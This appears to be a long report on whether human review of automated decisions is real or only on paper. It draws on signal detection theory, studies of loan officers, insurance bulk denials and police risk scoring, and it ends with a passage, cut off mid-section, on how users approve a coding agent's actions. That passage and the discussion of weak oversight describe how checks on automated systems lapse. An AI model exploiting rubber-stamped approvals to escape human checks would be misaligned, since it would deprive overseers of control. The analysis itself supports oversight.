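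Long periods of work are a separate problem. *Newsletter 19* (2018) from CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of false threats at airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as they continued. The EU limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

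### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer may miss errors because they look just like correct decisions, or because the reviewer wants very strong evidence before objecting. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. It assumes that each decision looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Errors look more wrong on average than correct decisions, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects when a decision looks wrong enough to pass a threshold.

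*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written *c*, shows where the threshold is. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the detection rate, and F is the false override rate. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer can't tell errors from correct decisions. A higher *c* means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

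The formulas can be applied to three of the imaginary reviewers used earlier to explain override rates, and to the experts who checked the teaching-video scores:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 50% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Inattentive | 5% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Arbitrary | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.9 |
| Teaching-video experts | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

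The experts caught almost as many errors as the attentive reviewer, but mainly because they objected more readily. They were worse than even the inattentive reviewer at telling errors from correct scores. Counting only the errors they caught would not have shown this.

The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. Suppose a manager tells the inattentive reviewer to be more suspicious, and the reviewer becomes as ready to object as the attentive one without getting any better at recognising errors. The detection rate would rise from 5% to 33%, and the false override rate from 0.1% to 3%. In 10,000 decisions with 400 errors, the reviewer would correct about 132 errors but overturn about 285 correct decisions, leaving more wrong decisions than if nobody had reviewed them. That could still be worthwhile for dangerous commands, where refusing a safe one causes a delay of a few seconds and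 approving a bad one may destroy a database. For loan decisions it would probably be a mistake, and the bank should instead give the reviewer better information or more time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that research consistently finds that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report them, rather than less able to recognise them. They also describe evidence that telling people after every case whether they were right can increase this reluctance, because they keep learning that there was nothing to find. A manager should therefore be wary of telling reviewers they were right each time they correctly approve a case.

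A system's design can also move the threshold. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some got help exploring the evidence, and some got no help. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, but the groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds shifted just as much. The participants were members of the public, so this is only weak evidence about professionals. Still, an organisation that changes how its software presents recommendations should repeat the planted-error test, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

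### Ethics and limits

A planted-error test deceives the people who take it. Employers can make it fairer by telling staff in advance that tests happen, without saying when. Airport screeners, for example, know that their software shows them false threats to monitor their performance. Staff should also learn their results. Managers should be slow to punish anyone, because a reviewer who catches two out of five planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

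Some errors are too dangerous to plant in live work. Airlines use simulators because nobody can safely disable the instruments on a passenger flight, and the doctors in Pakistan diagnosed fictional patients. These tests are less realistic, because a pilot in a simulator expects something to fail. A hospital can use old cases with known outcomes, but should keep them apart from current patients' records. Any organisation should also label planted cases once the test is over. Otherwise they will distort its override rate, and a system that learns from past decisions may learn from the planted errors.

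Tests can also create bad habits. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no planted image. They recommend adding frequent covert tests with real objects, which also check hand searches. A benefits office could do the equivalent by sending a complete false application through every stage, instead of altering one figure on the reviewer's screen.

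Finally, the assessor can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Staff who catch every false income may still miss a new kind of fraud, or a fault that makes the system slightly too harsh on thousands of applicants without making any single file look wrong.

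## Measuring the effect of authority that is not used

A planted-error test measures what reviewers do with errors that reach them. It doesn't measure errors that the system's makers prevented because they expected reviewers to refuse them. A right to override can therefore limit a system even if nobody uses it. But a reviewer who does nothing can use the same argument as an excuse, so an assessor needs evidence that somebody is acting differently because the right exists.

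### Anticipated reactions

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described how people can influence a decision without visibly doing anything. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, had said privately that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that the public had more influence than this suggests, because officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react, and so avoided policies they would later have to reverse.

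He called this the *rule of anticipated reactions*. He argued that a person or group that has made others reverse a decision at least once probably influences many of their other decisions too. By the same reasoning, a hospital that once made a supplier withdraw a feature may influence everything the supplier later designs for it.

Friedrich's rule starts from an observed reversal. If a reviewer has never overridden anything, the system's makers have much less reason to expect an override. Even one reversal is only a clue, because the makers may have forgotten it. Friedrich could point to what officials discussed when they made policy, and an assessor needs similar evidence from the system's makers.

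Researchers have tried to measure the effect of one such right, the US president's veto. It gives the president some influence over legislation even when it isn't formally used, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations*. In *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, Hassell and Kernell (2016) followed hundreds of riders, which are provisions that Congress attaches to spending bills to make the president accept an unwanted policy. Presidents had threatened vetoes over some riders but not others, and the threats brought the final legislation closer to what the president wanted.

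LSE's *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016) reports that a veto threat made the Senate 15% more likely to remove a rider, compared with similar riders that drew no threat. Threats also made filibusters, in which senators block a vote by prolonging debate, 14% more likely, but they had little or no effect in the House of Representatives. In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann studied 443 episodes of bargaining between presidents and Congress from 1946 to 1992 and also found that veto threats changed policy.

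These comparisons measure the effect of a threat, which is less than the effect of the veto power itself. Members of Congress also knew about the veto when they wrote the riders that drew no threat, and they may have left out others because a veto seemed certain. But presidents choose which riders to threaten, and if they pick ones that already have weak support, some of the 15% would have happened anyway.

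### When the boss stops checking

Aghion and Tirole's model helps distinguish a manager whose authority still matters from one who has given it up. In the model, a manager and an employee each try to find out which of several possible projects is best. The manager succeeds with probability *E* and the employee with probability *e*. For simplicity, each learns either everything or nothing.

If the manager is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the employee proposes. If only the employee is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The employee therefore has real authority with probability:

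(1 − E) × e

Suppose the manager is informed half the time and the employee 40% of the time. The employee then has real authority in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. Suppose also that the manager's favourite project is worth 100 to her. There is a 60% chance that the employee has the same favourite, and otherwise his favourite is worth nothing to her.

If the manager stops gathering information, *E* falls to zero. At first the employee works as before. In the model he then tries harder to find good projects, because he is more likely to get his way. The last column of the table assumes that his chance of being informed is 80% of the manager's chance of being uninformed, so it rises from 40% to 80%:

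| | Manager checks half the time | Manager stops, employee works as before | Manager stops, employee tries harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager decides | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Employee has real authority | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Nothing happens | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Proposals overruled | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Average value to the manager, before the cost of checking | 62 | 24 | 48 |

The manager never overrules the employee once she stops checking, but the same would be true if she still checked half the time and the employee always shared her preferences.

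In the last column, the manager loses 14 in value compared with the first, so she is better off if the effort of checking is worth more than that to her. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm can benefit from overloading its managers, because a manager with time to spare can't credibly promise not to interfere. Their argument depends on the employee responding with more effort. A scoring formula can't do that, so a manager who stops checking one is in the middle column unless the people behind the formula put in more effort.

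A boss may also let small matters pass and intervene only in important ones, to build a reputation for restraint. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the boss knows what she is letting through. An assessor who suspects such restraint should measure the override rate separately for the most important decisions. Aghion and Tirole also warn that a count of overruled proposals leaves out those that subordinates never made because they knew the boss would refuse.

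### How loan officers responded to a second check

Bank lending provides direct evidence that people change their proposals because they expect someone to check them. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examines 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed for small businesses. A computer model first calculated a rating from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest), using the company's accounts and the loan officer's answers to seven questions on topics such as management quality. The loan officer could then override the result by giving a reason.

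Loan officers proposed the ratings, and a credit officer had to approve about 77% of them and could correct them. The rest became final as soon as the loan officer proposed them. Loan officers knew in advance whether a rating would need approval, because that depended on their rank and on how much the bank had lent the client. They also had a reason to want high ratings, since their pay and promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while the credit officers' did not.

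Loan officers used their judgement about as often whether or not a credit officer had to approve the rating, but they raised ratings more when approval was required. They raised them by an average of 0.28 grades with approval and 0.06 without it. After accounting for differences between clients and between loan officers, Brown and colleagues estimated the gap at about 0.2 grades. Credit officers then lowered the ratings by 0.12 grades on average.

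On simple averages, ratings that went through a second check ended up more generous than ratings that nobody checked. The checked ratings finished 0.16 grades above what they would have been without the loan officers' judgement, compared with 0.06 for the unchecked ones. An auditor who counted only the corrections would miss this and conclude that the second check made ratings stricter by 0.12 grades. The loan officers seem to have proposed higher ratings because they expected the check to lower them, whereas Friedrich's officials avoided what the public would reject.

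Loan officers also learnt to inflate ratings where credit officers were less likely to correct them. Credit officers reversed about one in six of the loan officers' overrides, but hardly reacted to favourable answers to the seven questions, which were harder to check. Inexperienced loan officers inflated ratings mainly through overrides, while experienced ones relied more on the answers. A bank could therefore see fewer overrides and fewer corrections as its loan officers gained experience, even though they were inflating ratings just as much.

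Loan officers didn't change their behaviour after a credit officer corrected them. Brown and colleagues infer that the loan officers had expected the correction, but it could also be that a correction had too few consequences for them to matter.

The second check doesn't seem to have made ratings more accurate. At the two banks with data on defaults, clients whose ratings the loan officers had raised were less likely to default, whether or not a credit officer was involved. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relationship with default. With only 161 defaults, however, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

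The banks didn't decide at random which ratings needed approval. Three required it for almost every rating and two for almost none, so other differences between the banks could explain part of the gap. Only one bank had many ratings of both kinds. The gap at that bank was about half as large, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the loan officers' experience. The study is good evidence that a count of corrections can mislead, but weaker evidence of how much a second check inflates ratings.

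### When a machine can anticipate its overseer

A loan officer can guess what a credit officer will say, but a fixed scoring formula gives an applicant the same score whether or not anyone will review the score. An automated system can adjust to its overseer only if its design, training or settings reflect past or likely overrides.

Designers may change a rule after repeated overrides, or drop a feature before release because they know the customer's staff would refuse to use it. Staff can also change a setting, such as a cut-off score, after reviewers complain about it. If the supplier retrains the system on final decisions, the reviewers' corrections become part of its training data.

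An assessor can begin with the version history. Suppose a system has not been retrained or had its settings changed for three years, and its designers did not consider the reviewers. Then the reviewers' unused authority can't be what keeps its output acceptable. If the override rate fell during those years, either the cases or the reviewers changed.

The people who supply the system's information can anticipate a review even if the system can't predict one. At the Swiss banks, the computer model stayed the same, but loan officers changed the answers they entered. An assessor should compare the information staff enter when they expect a review with what they enter when they don't.

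A system trained on reviewers' approvals may learn to avoid only the mistakes they notice, so a fall in overrides after retraining doesn't prove that the system has improved.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the right

The most direct way to measure a right's effect is to compare outcomes with and without it. Brown and colleagues compared ratings that needed approval with ratings that didn't. The closure of the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor allowed an unplanned comparison, and a lender that brings back its loan officers after a period of AI-only decisions could plan one.

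An organisation that makes many similar decisions can choose at random which ones a person may override. It can then compare the final outcomes of the two groups, such as the share of benefit claims that an independent team finds were wrongly decided. The comparison needs many cases if errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 4% to 3%, the organisation would need about 5,300 decisions in each group.

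An experiment that withdraws the override right from one group of reviewers and leaves it with another can entirely miss how the right affects the system's design. If the same version of the system makes the recommendations in both groups, both benefit equally from any improvement its designers made because of the reviewers. The experiment then measures only the corrections that reviewers make while it runs. To measure how designers respond in anticipation of review, the organisation would have to withdraw the right from whole offices or regions, run a separate version of the system in each, and wait for the versions to diverge. This might take only a few weeks for a system that retrains every night, but it would take several years for one that is updated once a year.

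Comparisons between whole offices usually include only a few offices, so one unusual office can distort the result. If the right to override is withdrawn temporarily, staff who know it will return may behave as if they still had it. Withdrawing the right may also be illegal or dangerous. It is safer to introduce it gradually where nobody had it before and compare the offices that get it early with those that get it late.

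This method is also poor at measuring rights that people need only in emergencies. If a kill switch prevents one disaster every ten years, a one-year comparison has about a 90% chance of including no occasion to use it, in which case the switch would appear to have no effect.

### Tracing overrides into the system

An assessor can also check whether past overrides changed anything. The assessor groups the overrides by reason and searches the supplier's change log, training data and settings for changes made in response to each group.

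Suppose loan officers overrode 120 refusals in three months because the system had treated seasonal workers as unemployed. The supplier corrected the rule in April, and officers made only 10 such overrides in the next three months. If a sample of accepted decisions also shows that the system now handles seasonal workers correctly, the fall in overrides is evidence that the officers influenced the system. If the log instead contains 120 complaints and no response from the supplier, the officers can correct individual decisions but have no influence over the system.

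Even if the supplier changed the rule after the overrides, it may have done so because another customer complained, so the assessor should look for a message or meeting note that connects the change with the overrides. It also helps to take the ten most important changes of the past year and ask what prompted each one.

Traces of this kind start with overrides that happened, so they miss the ones that designers expected and avoided. Sir Eyre Crowe made this mistake when he counted only the policies that the Foreign Office had reversed. Design documents and interviews can fill some of the gap, especially if the assessor asks for a specific option that the designers rejected because they expected a reviewer to refuse it. A supplier benefits from saying that it always considers its customers' staff, so a dated document is much better evidence than a recollection.

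### The human's share of causal responsibility

A third approach uses only a record of what the system recommended and what finally happened. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the variation in final decisions the system's output leaves unexplained. They attribute the rest to the human. For a system that gives a recommendation *Y* and a person who then decides on an action *Z*, the human's share is:

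human's share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

*H* is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z)

The entropy of the final decision is 1 if yes and no are equally likely and 0 if the decision is always the same. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the final decision once we know the recommendation. The share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated.

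Suppose a system recommends approving 500 loan applications and refusing another 500, and a loan officer overrides 50 recommendations of each kind:

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends approval | 450 | 50 |
| System recommends refusal | 50 | 450 |

The officer approves 500 applications, which is half of them, so H(Z) is 1. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that the officer followed it and a 10% chance that the officer didn't. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47. The officer's share is therefore 47%, although the override rate is 10%. If the override rate were 3% on each side, the share would be 19%.

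The share depends on how predictable the officer's decisions are, not on how good they are. An officer who overrode 3% of recommendations at random would also have a share of 19%. An officer who decided every case by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%. The share would be 0% for an officer who always did the opposite of what the system recommended, because the recommendation would still determine every decision.

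A low share isn't necessarily a fault either. Douer and Meyer calculated the share that a perfectly rational person would have. When the system had the same goals as the person and its sensitivity (*d′*) was more than twice the person's, that share was below 20%. The share was higher when the person and the system put very different values on the possible errors, because the person had good reason to disagree even with an accurate system.

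They tested the measure on 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, with help from a system that showed a red or green light. The researchers made the task harder for half of the students, and each student worked with both a weak and an accurate system:

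| Student's *d′* | System's *d′* | Ideal human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The students with the harder task kept almost four times the ideal share when they worked with the accurate system. Together with the system, they reached a *d′* of only 2.0, so they would have done better by just following the light. A buyer who required a human share of at least 40% would have approved this arrangement. The task was artificial, but the result is a good reason not to set a minimum human share.

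The measure is least suitable for detecting authority that has an effect without being used. It takes the system's recommendation as given, so any changes made to the system because of reviewers count as the system's contribution. If a supplier corrected every rule that reviewers objected to, until they had nothing left to override, the reviewers' measured share would fall to zero even though their influence was at its greatest.

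Douer and Meyer's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the person changes over time. If either does, Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation until the result settles. This gives a reliable figure for the person's remaining direct influence, but the assessor still has to trace past overrides to find out why that influence is low.

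## Recognising control that exists only on paper

A contract can give a person the final say while the person's working conditions make it almost impossible to use it. Seven conditions make this likely, and an assessor can look for signs of each:

| Condition | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing costs more effort or risk than agreeing | Only one of the two answers needs a written reason, extra screens or a manager's approval |
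| Each reviewer has too many cases | A proper check of every case would take more hours than the reviewers work |
| Reviewers know nothing beyond what the system shows | The reasons for overrides never mention a fact that the system lacked |
| Reviewers have no time to act | The log contains overrides made after the decision had taken effect |
| Targets reward agreement or speed | Appraisals and bonuses count closed cases or departures from the system's output |
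| Competitors save by checking less | The firm cuts review staff after a tender or price cut, although the caseload is the same |
| The buyer asks only whether a human is present | Reports to the buyer state that a person reviewed every case, but not how many outcomes changed |

Too many cases, missing information or a missed deadline can each make checking impossible, so any one of them may be enough to mean that control exists only on paper. The other four only make checking unrewarding, and conscientious people will sometimes check anyway.

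### When disagreeing costs more

A reviewer can usually accept a recommendation with a click. Rejecting it may mean writing a reason, persuading a manager and taking the blame if the rejection turns out badly. Suppose accepting takes 10 seconds, rejecting takes 5 minutes, and a caseworker disagrees with 12 of the day's 60 recommendations. Rejecting all 12 would take an hour. If the day is already full, the caseworker will probably let the less serious mistakes stand.

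Staff at the Polish job centres had to give a justification only when they changed a profile, and even those who were critical of the program were reluctant to correct it. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, traces this reluctance partly to government policy and to how the job centres were run. It also discusses electronic surveillance and working conditions. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish program, adds the caseworkers' professionalism and the technology itself as factors. Training staff to trust the computer less would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved.

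Staff supplied the answers to about two thirds of the program's 24 questions, and nobody knows how often they chose answers to get the profile they wanted instead of correcting it afterwards. The ministry later changed its target shares for the three profiles from 20%, 60% and 20% to 15%, 70% and 15%. The actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society. Staff's choice of answers may explain part of the difference, but people with good prospects also find jobs and leave the register sooner, which would shrink the first profile. An assessor with access to the scores could check whether unusually many were just past a boundary between profiles, which would suggest that staff chose answers to get a particular result.

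The UK Home Office uses a newer tool with a similar imbalance. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends what action a caseworker should consider next. Staff have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one, according to training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and the Guardian described in November 2024.

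The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) settled a dispute about how much of its guidance the Home Office had to publish. In that dispute, the Home Office said that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because a caseworker still has to enter it in another system. An acceptance could therefore create more work overall than a rejection, even though a rejection requires a written reason. An assessor has to time both from start to finish to compare them.

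The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the guidance secret, not whether caseworkers exercise judgement. The Home Office's explanation didn't include how often caseworkers reject a recommendation, so we can't tell from it whether having to give a written reason discourages them from doing so.

Auditors need written reasons for overrides to see what reviewers disagree about. Rather than abolish these reasons, a manager could require a short reason for a random sample of acceptances. This would make accepting and overriding more equal in effort, and would show whether staff can explain why they agreed.

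Sometimes the extra effort falls on the person affected. Polish doctors and hospitals use the e-WUŚ system to check whether patients have health insurance. GISWatch reports that a patient whom the system wrongly shows as uninsured can still see a doctor by signing a statement, but must provide proof within two weeks. This works well in most cases, but badly for migrants without a national ID number and homeless people without documents, whose records are also the most likely to be incomplete.

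Fear of blame can also discourage people from overriding a system. A caseworker who makes a bad override takes all the blame, whereas others will partly blame the computer if the caseworker accepts a bad recommendation. Superiors make overriding riskier for the caseworker when they treat frequent overrides as a warning sign, as US bank examiners do.

### Too many cases

In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported on internal records of the health insurer Cigna. A system called PXDX flagged claims whose treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors could then deny them without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. Even someone who did nothing else for 160 working hours would have had less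 than 10 seconds per claim.

In an interview quoted in the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor said of the process, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

The doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully and still averaged 1.2 seconds per claim. But they could have spent two minutes on at most 1% of the claims, even if they spent no time on the rest.

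The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in California, alleging that it broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review. Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify the coding of claims for common, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care.

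Cigna's reply makes the denials look less harmful, although patients could still receive unexpected bills. It doesn't answer the complaint about the doctors. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. If comparing two codes is enough to settle a claim, the doctor's signature serves only to satisfy that rule.

Heavy workloads may also keep reviewers from overriding a system when they otherwise would. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, studied the police risk-scoring program VioGén. Officers raised the score in 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked, according to the audit's text in the AI Incident Database. Workload doesn't make the score more accurate, so if officers override it less often on busy days and the mix of cases is the same, they are missing errors or leaving them uncorrected.

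The evidence for this is fairly weak. Eticas reports in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that it offered Spain's Interior Ministry a free, confidential audit from 2018 onwards, but the ministry didn't take it up. Eticas therefore worked from outside, using reverse engineering and interviews, and says its sample of victims and lawyers was not representative. Its figure of 95% for accepted scores also matches the one in the 2014 study that AlgorithmWatch cites, so the two may not be independent. The police could settle the question by comparing override rates on busy and quiet days.

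The score determines what protection a woman gets, so it matters whether officers check it. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, while at the highest they give her an alarm button. The Star describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the score, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, went free the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

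The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall, so a system can do a lot of good even if the people who are supposed to check it rarely change anything. But the ministry then has one safeguard instead of two, and shouldn't count on officers to catch the formula's mistakes.

### Too little information or time

A reviewer who sees only a score and the data behind it can check the arithmetic but has little basis for a different conclusion. The Chinese loan officers did best when they had learnt something that wasn't in the model's data. Polish caseworkers and Spanish police officers also have such information, because they talk to the person concerned.

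Reviewers may not know what the system has already taken into account. The Polish ministry kept the scoring formula secret, arguing that unemployed people would otherwise manipulate their answers. Suppose a caseworker learnt that a woman couldn't work evenings because she had no childcare. The caseworker couldn't tell whether to correct her profile without knowing whether the formula had already counted this. Keeping a formula from the public is a poor reason to leave reviewers uninformed, because an organisation can still explain it to its own staff.

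The people affected could supply missing information if they knew what the system had decided, but Eticas reports that only 35% of women knew their VioGén risk score. A woman who doesn't know the police have classed her as low risk has no reason to tell them what they missed.

Reviewers need time to act before a decision takes effect, as well as enough time for each case. A benefits officer with only five files can't prevent a wrong payment if the list arrives at five o'clock and the computer sends the money at four. In flying and trading, the deadline depends on how fast harm develops, but in an office somebody usually chose it and can move it. The Home Office's separate step for entering an action gives caseworkers a chance to intervene, provided that they reconsider the recommendation and don't simply copy it across.

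### Targets that reward agreement

Managers can leave staff the formal right to override a system but make it hard to use. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' nursing home stays within 3% of an algorithm's forecast, and later within 1%. Suppose the algorithm predicts an average stay of 20 days and a manager applies the 1% margin to a group of 100 patients. Staff can then add only 20 days in total. If one patient needs another two weeks, only 6 extra days are left for the other 99.

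Families of patients sued UnitedHealth over the algorithm. The company said that the lawsuit had no merit. It said that the tool helps staff and families plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, which follow the criteria of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Even if that description is accurate, the target could still weaken the staff's control, because people who have to stay within 1% of a forecast have little freedom to depart from it.

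Speed targets also discourage overrides, even though they don't mention the algorithm. If reviewers have to close 100 cases a day and agreeing is quicker, they will fall behind whenever they disagree. An assessor should therefore read appraisal forms and bonus rules as well as the oversight procedure. The assessor can also ask reviewers what happened the last time somebody had an unusually high override rate.

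### When checking stops paying

Careful review costs money, and customers can't easily see whether it happens. Suppose two firms bid to process 100,000 decisions, and reviewers cost $60 an hour. Five minutes of reading costs $5 per decision, while a ten-second click costs about 17 cents. The firm that only clicks can bid about $483,000 less. If the buyer compares prices and asks only whether a human reviews each decision, the cheaper firm will win, and the careful firm will have to read less or lose business.

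Guts and Growth's *How insurance companies save millions in denying care* (2023), a blog post that quotes ProPublica's investigation, says that systems like Cigna's for denying claims in bulk have existed throughout the industry, including one at UnitedHealthcare. An insurer that reads every file therefore has costs that some of its rivals avoid. This doesn't show that competition caused bulk denial, since each insurer could have adopted it simply to save money.

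A simple calculation shows when a firm has a reason to stop checking. Suppose that a proper check costs *k* per decision and each uncaught error costs the firm *L*. With *e* again as the system's error rate and *d* as the detection rate, review pays for the firm only when:

e × d × L > k

Let each check cost $5 and catch half of the errors. An uncaught error costs the firm $100 in complaints and corrections, and it costs the person affected $1,000. Checking 10,000 decisions costs $50,000, with these results:

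| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors caught | Saved by the firm | Saved by the people affected | Firm's gain or loss after paying for review | Gain or loss for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 600 | $60,000 | $600,000 | +$10,000 | +$610,000 |
| 4% | 200 | $20,000 | $200,000 | −$30,000 | +$170,000 |
| 0.5% | 25 | $2,500 | $25,000 | −$47,500 | −$22,500 |

Review costs a firm more than it saves once the error rate falls below 10%, but it is still worthwhile for the firm and the people affected combined until the rate falls below about 0.9%. Between these rates, the firm saves money by not checking, but the people affected lose more than it saves. A firm can therefore start with careful review and end up with control that exists only on paper, just because its system has improved. The calculation leaves out correct decisions that reviewers overturn by mistake. Including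 them would lower the estimated value of review.

A buyer can change the firm's incentive by charging it for uncaught errors. At an error rate of 4%, review is worth its cost to the firm once each uncaught error costs the firm $250. Each one already costs it $100, so a charge of $150 would be enough. If independent checks find only one uncaught error in ten, the buyer has to charge $1,500 for each error found.

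Wrongful insurance denials are harder to deal with because the insurer gains from them. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a $500 claim. If a reviewer catches the mistake, the insurer pays the $500. If nobody catches it, the insurer pays only if the patient appeals, plus $100 to handle the appeal. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. At that rate, an uncaught mistake costs the insurer $1.20 on average.

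The insurer in this example would lose money by catching mistakes even if review were free. Catching them would save it money only if more than 83% of wrongly denied patients appealed. Patients with a good case probably appeal more often than others, and an insurer also has to consider lawsuits, regulators and customers who leave. Still, the example shows why a buyer shouldn't expect a firm to look hard for errors that benefit it.

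### Buyers who never ask what changed

A supplier can truthfully report that a person reviewed every decision even if nobody has changed one for a year. The buyer should also ask how many decisions reviewers changed, out of how many, and why. The Home Office told the ICO that it checks IPIC's rules and data every year using random samples. These checks may find faulty recommendations, but they won't show whether caseworkers would have rejected them. It is sensible to have no target for rejections, but the department can still count them.

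Asking staff why they override a system isn't enough if nobody acts on their answers. Poland's labour ministry analysed the reasons staff gave for changing jobseekers' automated profiles in 2014, yet changes were rare throughout the program. The ministry could have compared offices where managers discouraged changes with offices where they didn't, or had an independent reviewer reassess a sample of the profiles staff had accepted.

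A court may not examine whether people really control a system either. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules because the minister had specified the personal data in a regulation, when the constitution required a statute. The government dropped the program the next year. The ruling didn't depend on whether caseworkers had any real control, so surviving a legal challenge brought on other grounds may be weak evidence that people control a system.

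### When the signs mislead

Inattentive people sometimes override a machine instead of agreeing with it. Clinicians, for example, often override medication alerts, and some of those overrides are careless. In a 2014 study of prescribing for US outpatients, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 78% of warnings about patients' kidney function and 77% of warnings about allergies. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

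Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although overriding was usually right for allergy alerts and usually wrong for kidney alerts. Dismissing an alert takes a click, while following it means changing the prescription, so a prescriber who doesn't read the alerts will override them. The easiest response for a caseworker is usually to accept the recommendation, but for a doctor with an alert on the screen it is usually to reject it. An assessor should therefore find out which response takes the least effort before deciding whether a high or a low override rate is the warning sign.

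An expensive override right can also be worth keeping even if it is very rarely used, for the same reason that people insure their houses. Suppose a warehouse company spends $20,000 a year training and drilling staff to stop its robots in an emergency. Each year there is a 1 in 500 chance of a fault that would cause $50 million of damage, and trained staff would prevent the damage 60% of the time. The right is worth 0.002 × 0.6 × $50 million, or $60,000 a year, which is three times its cost. Yet there is a 98% chance that no such fault will occur in the next ten years.

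If the company stops the drills and the staff's chance of a successful override falls to 5%, the override right is worth only $5,000 a year. The company's contracts and override rate will look the same. To tell whether the right still works, an assessor needs the records of recent drills, including how long the staff took and what went wrong.

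## Approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, reading files, changing them and running commands. Its maker can count how often users approve its actions, whereas few employers know how often their staff accept a computer's recommendation. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people answer the approval prompts of its coding agent, Claude Code, and then stopped showing most of those prompts by default.

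### What the person sees

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It reads files in the project folder without asking. The approval prompt shows the proposed command, and the user can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again. When several requests are waiting, a counter such as "2 of 5" appears. Until an update in October 2026, a new prompt could cover the one the user was reading, according to Anthropic's release notes.

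A user asked to approve an agent's command may not be able to tell from the command alone what it will do. For example, it may delete whatever folder a variable refers to, so the user has to look up the folder's name elsewhere. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes, while clicking through them at two seconds each would take about seven minutes.

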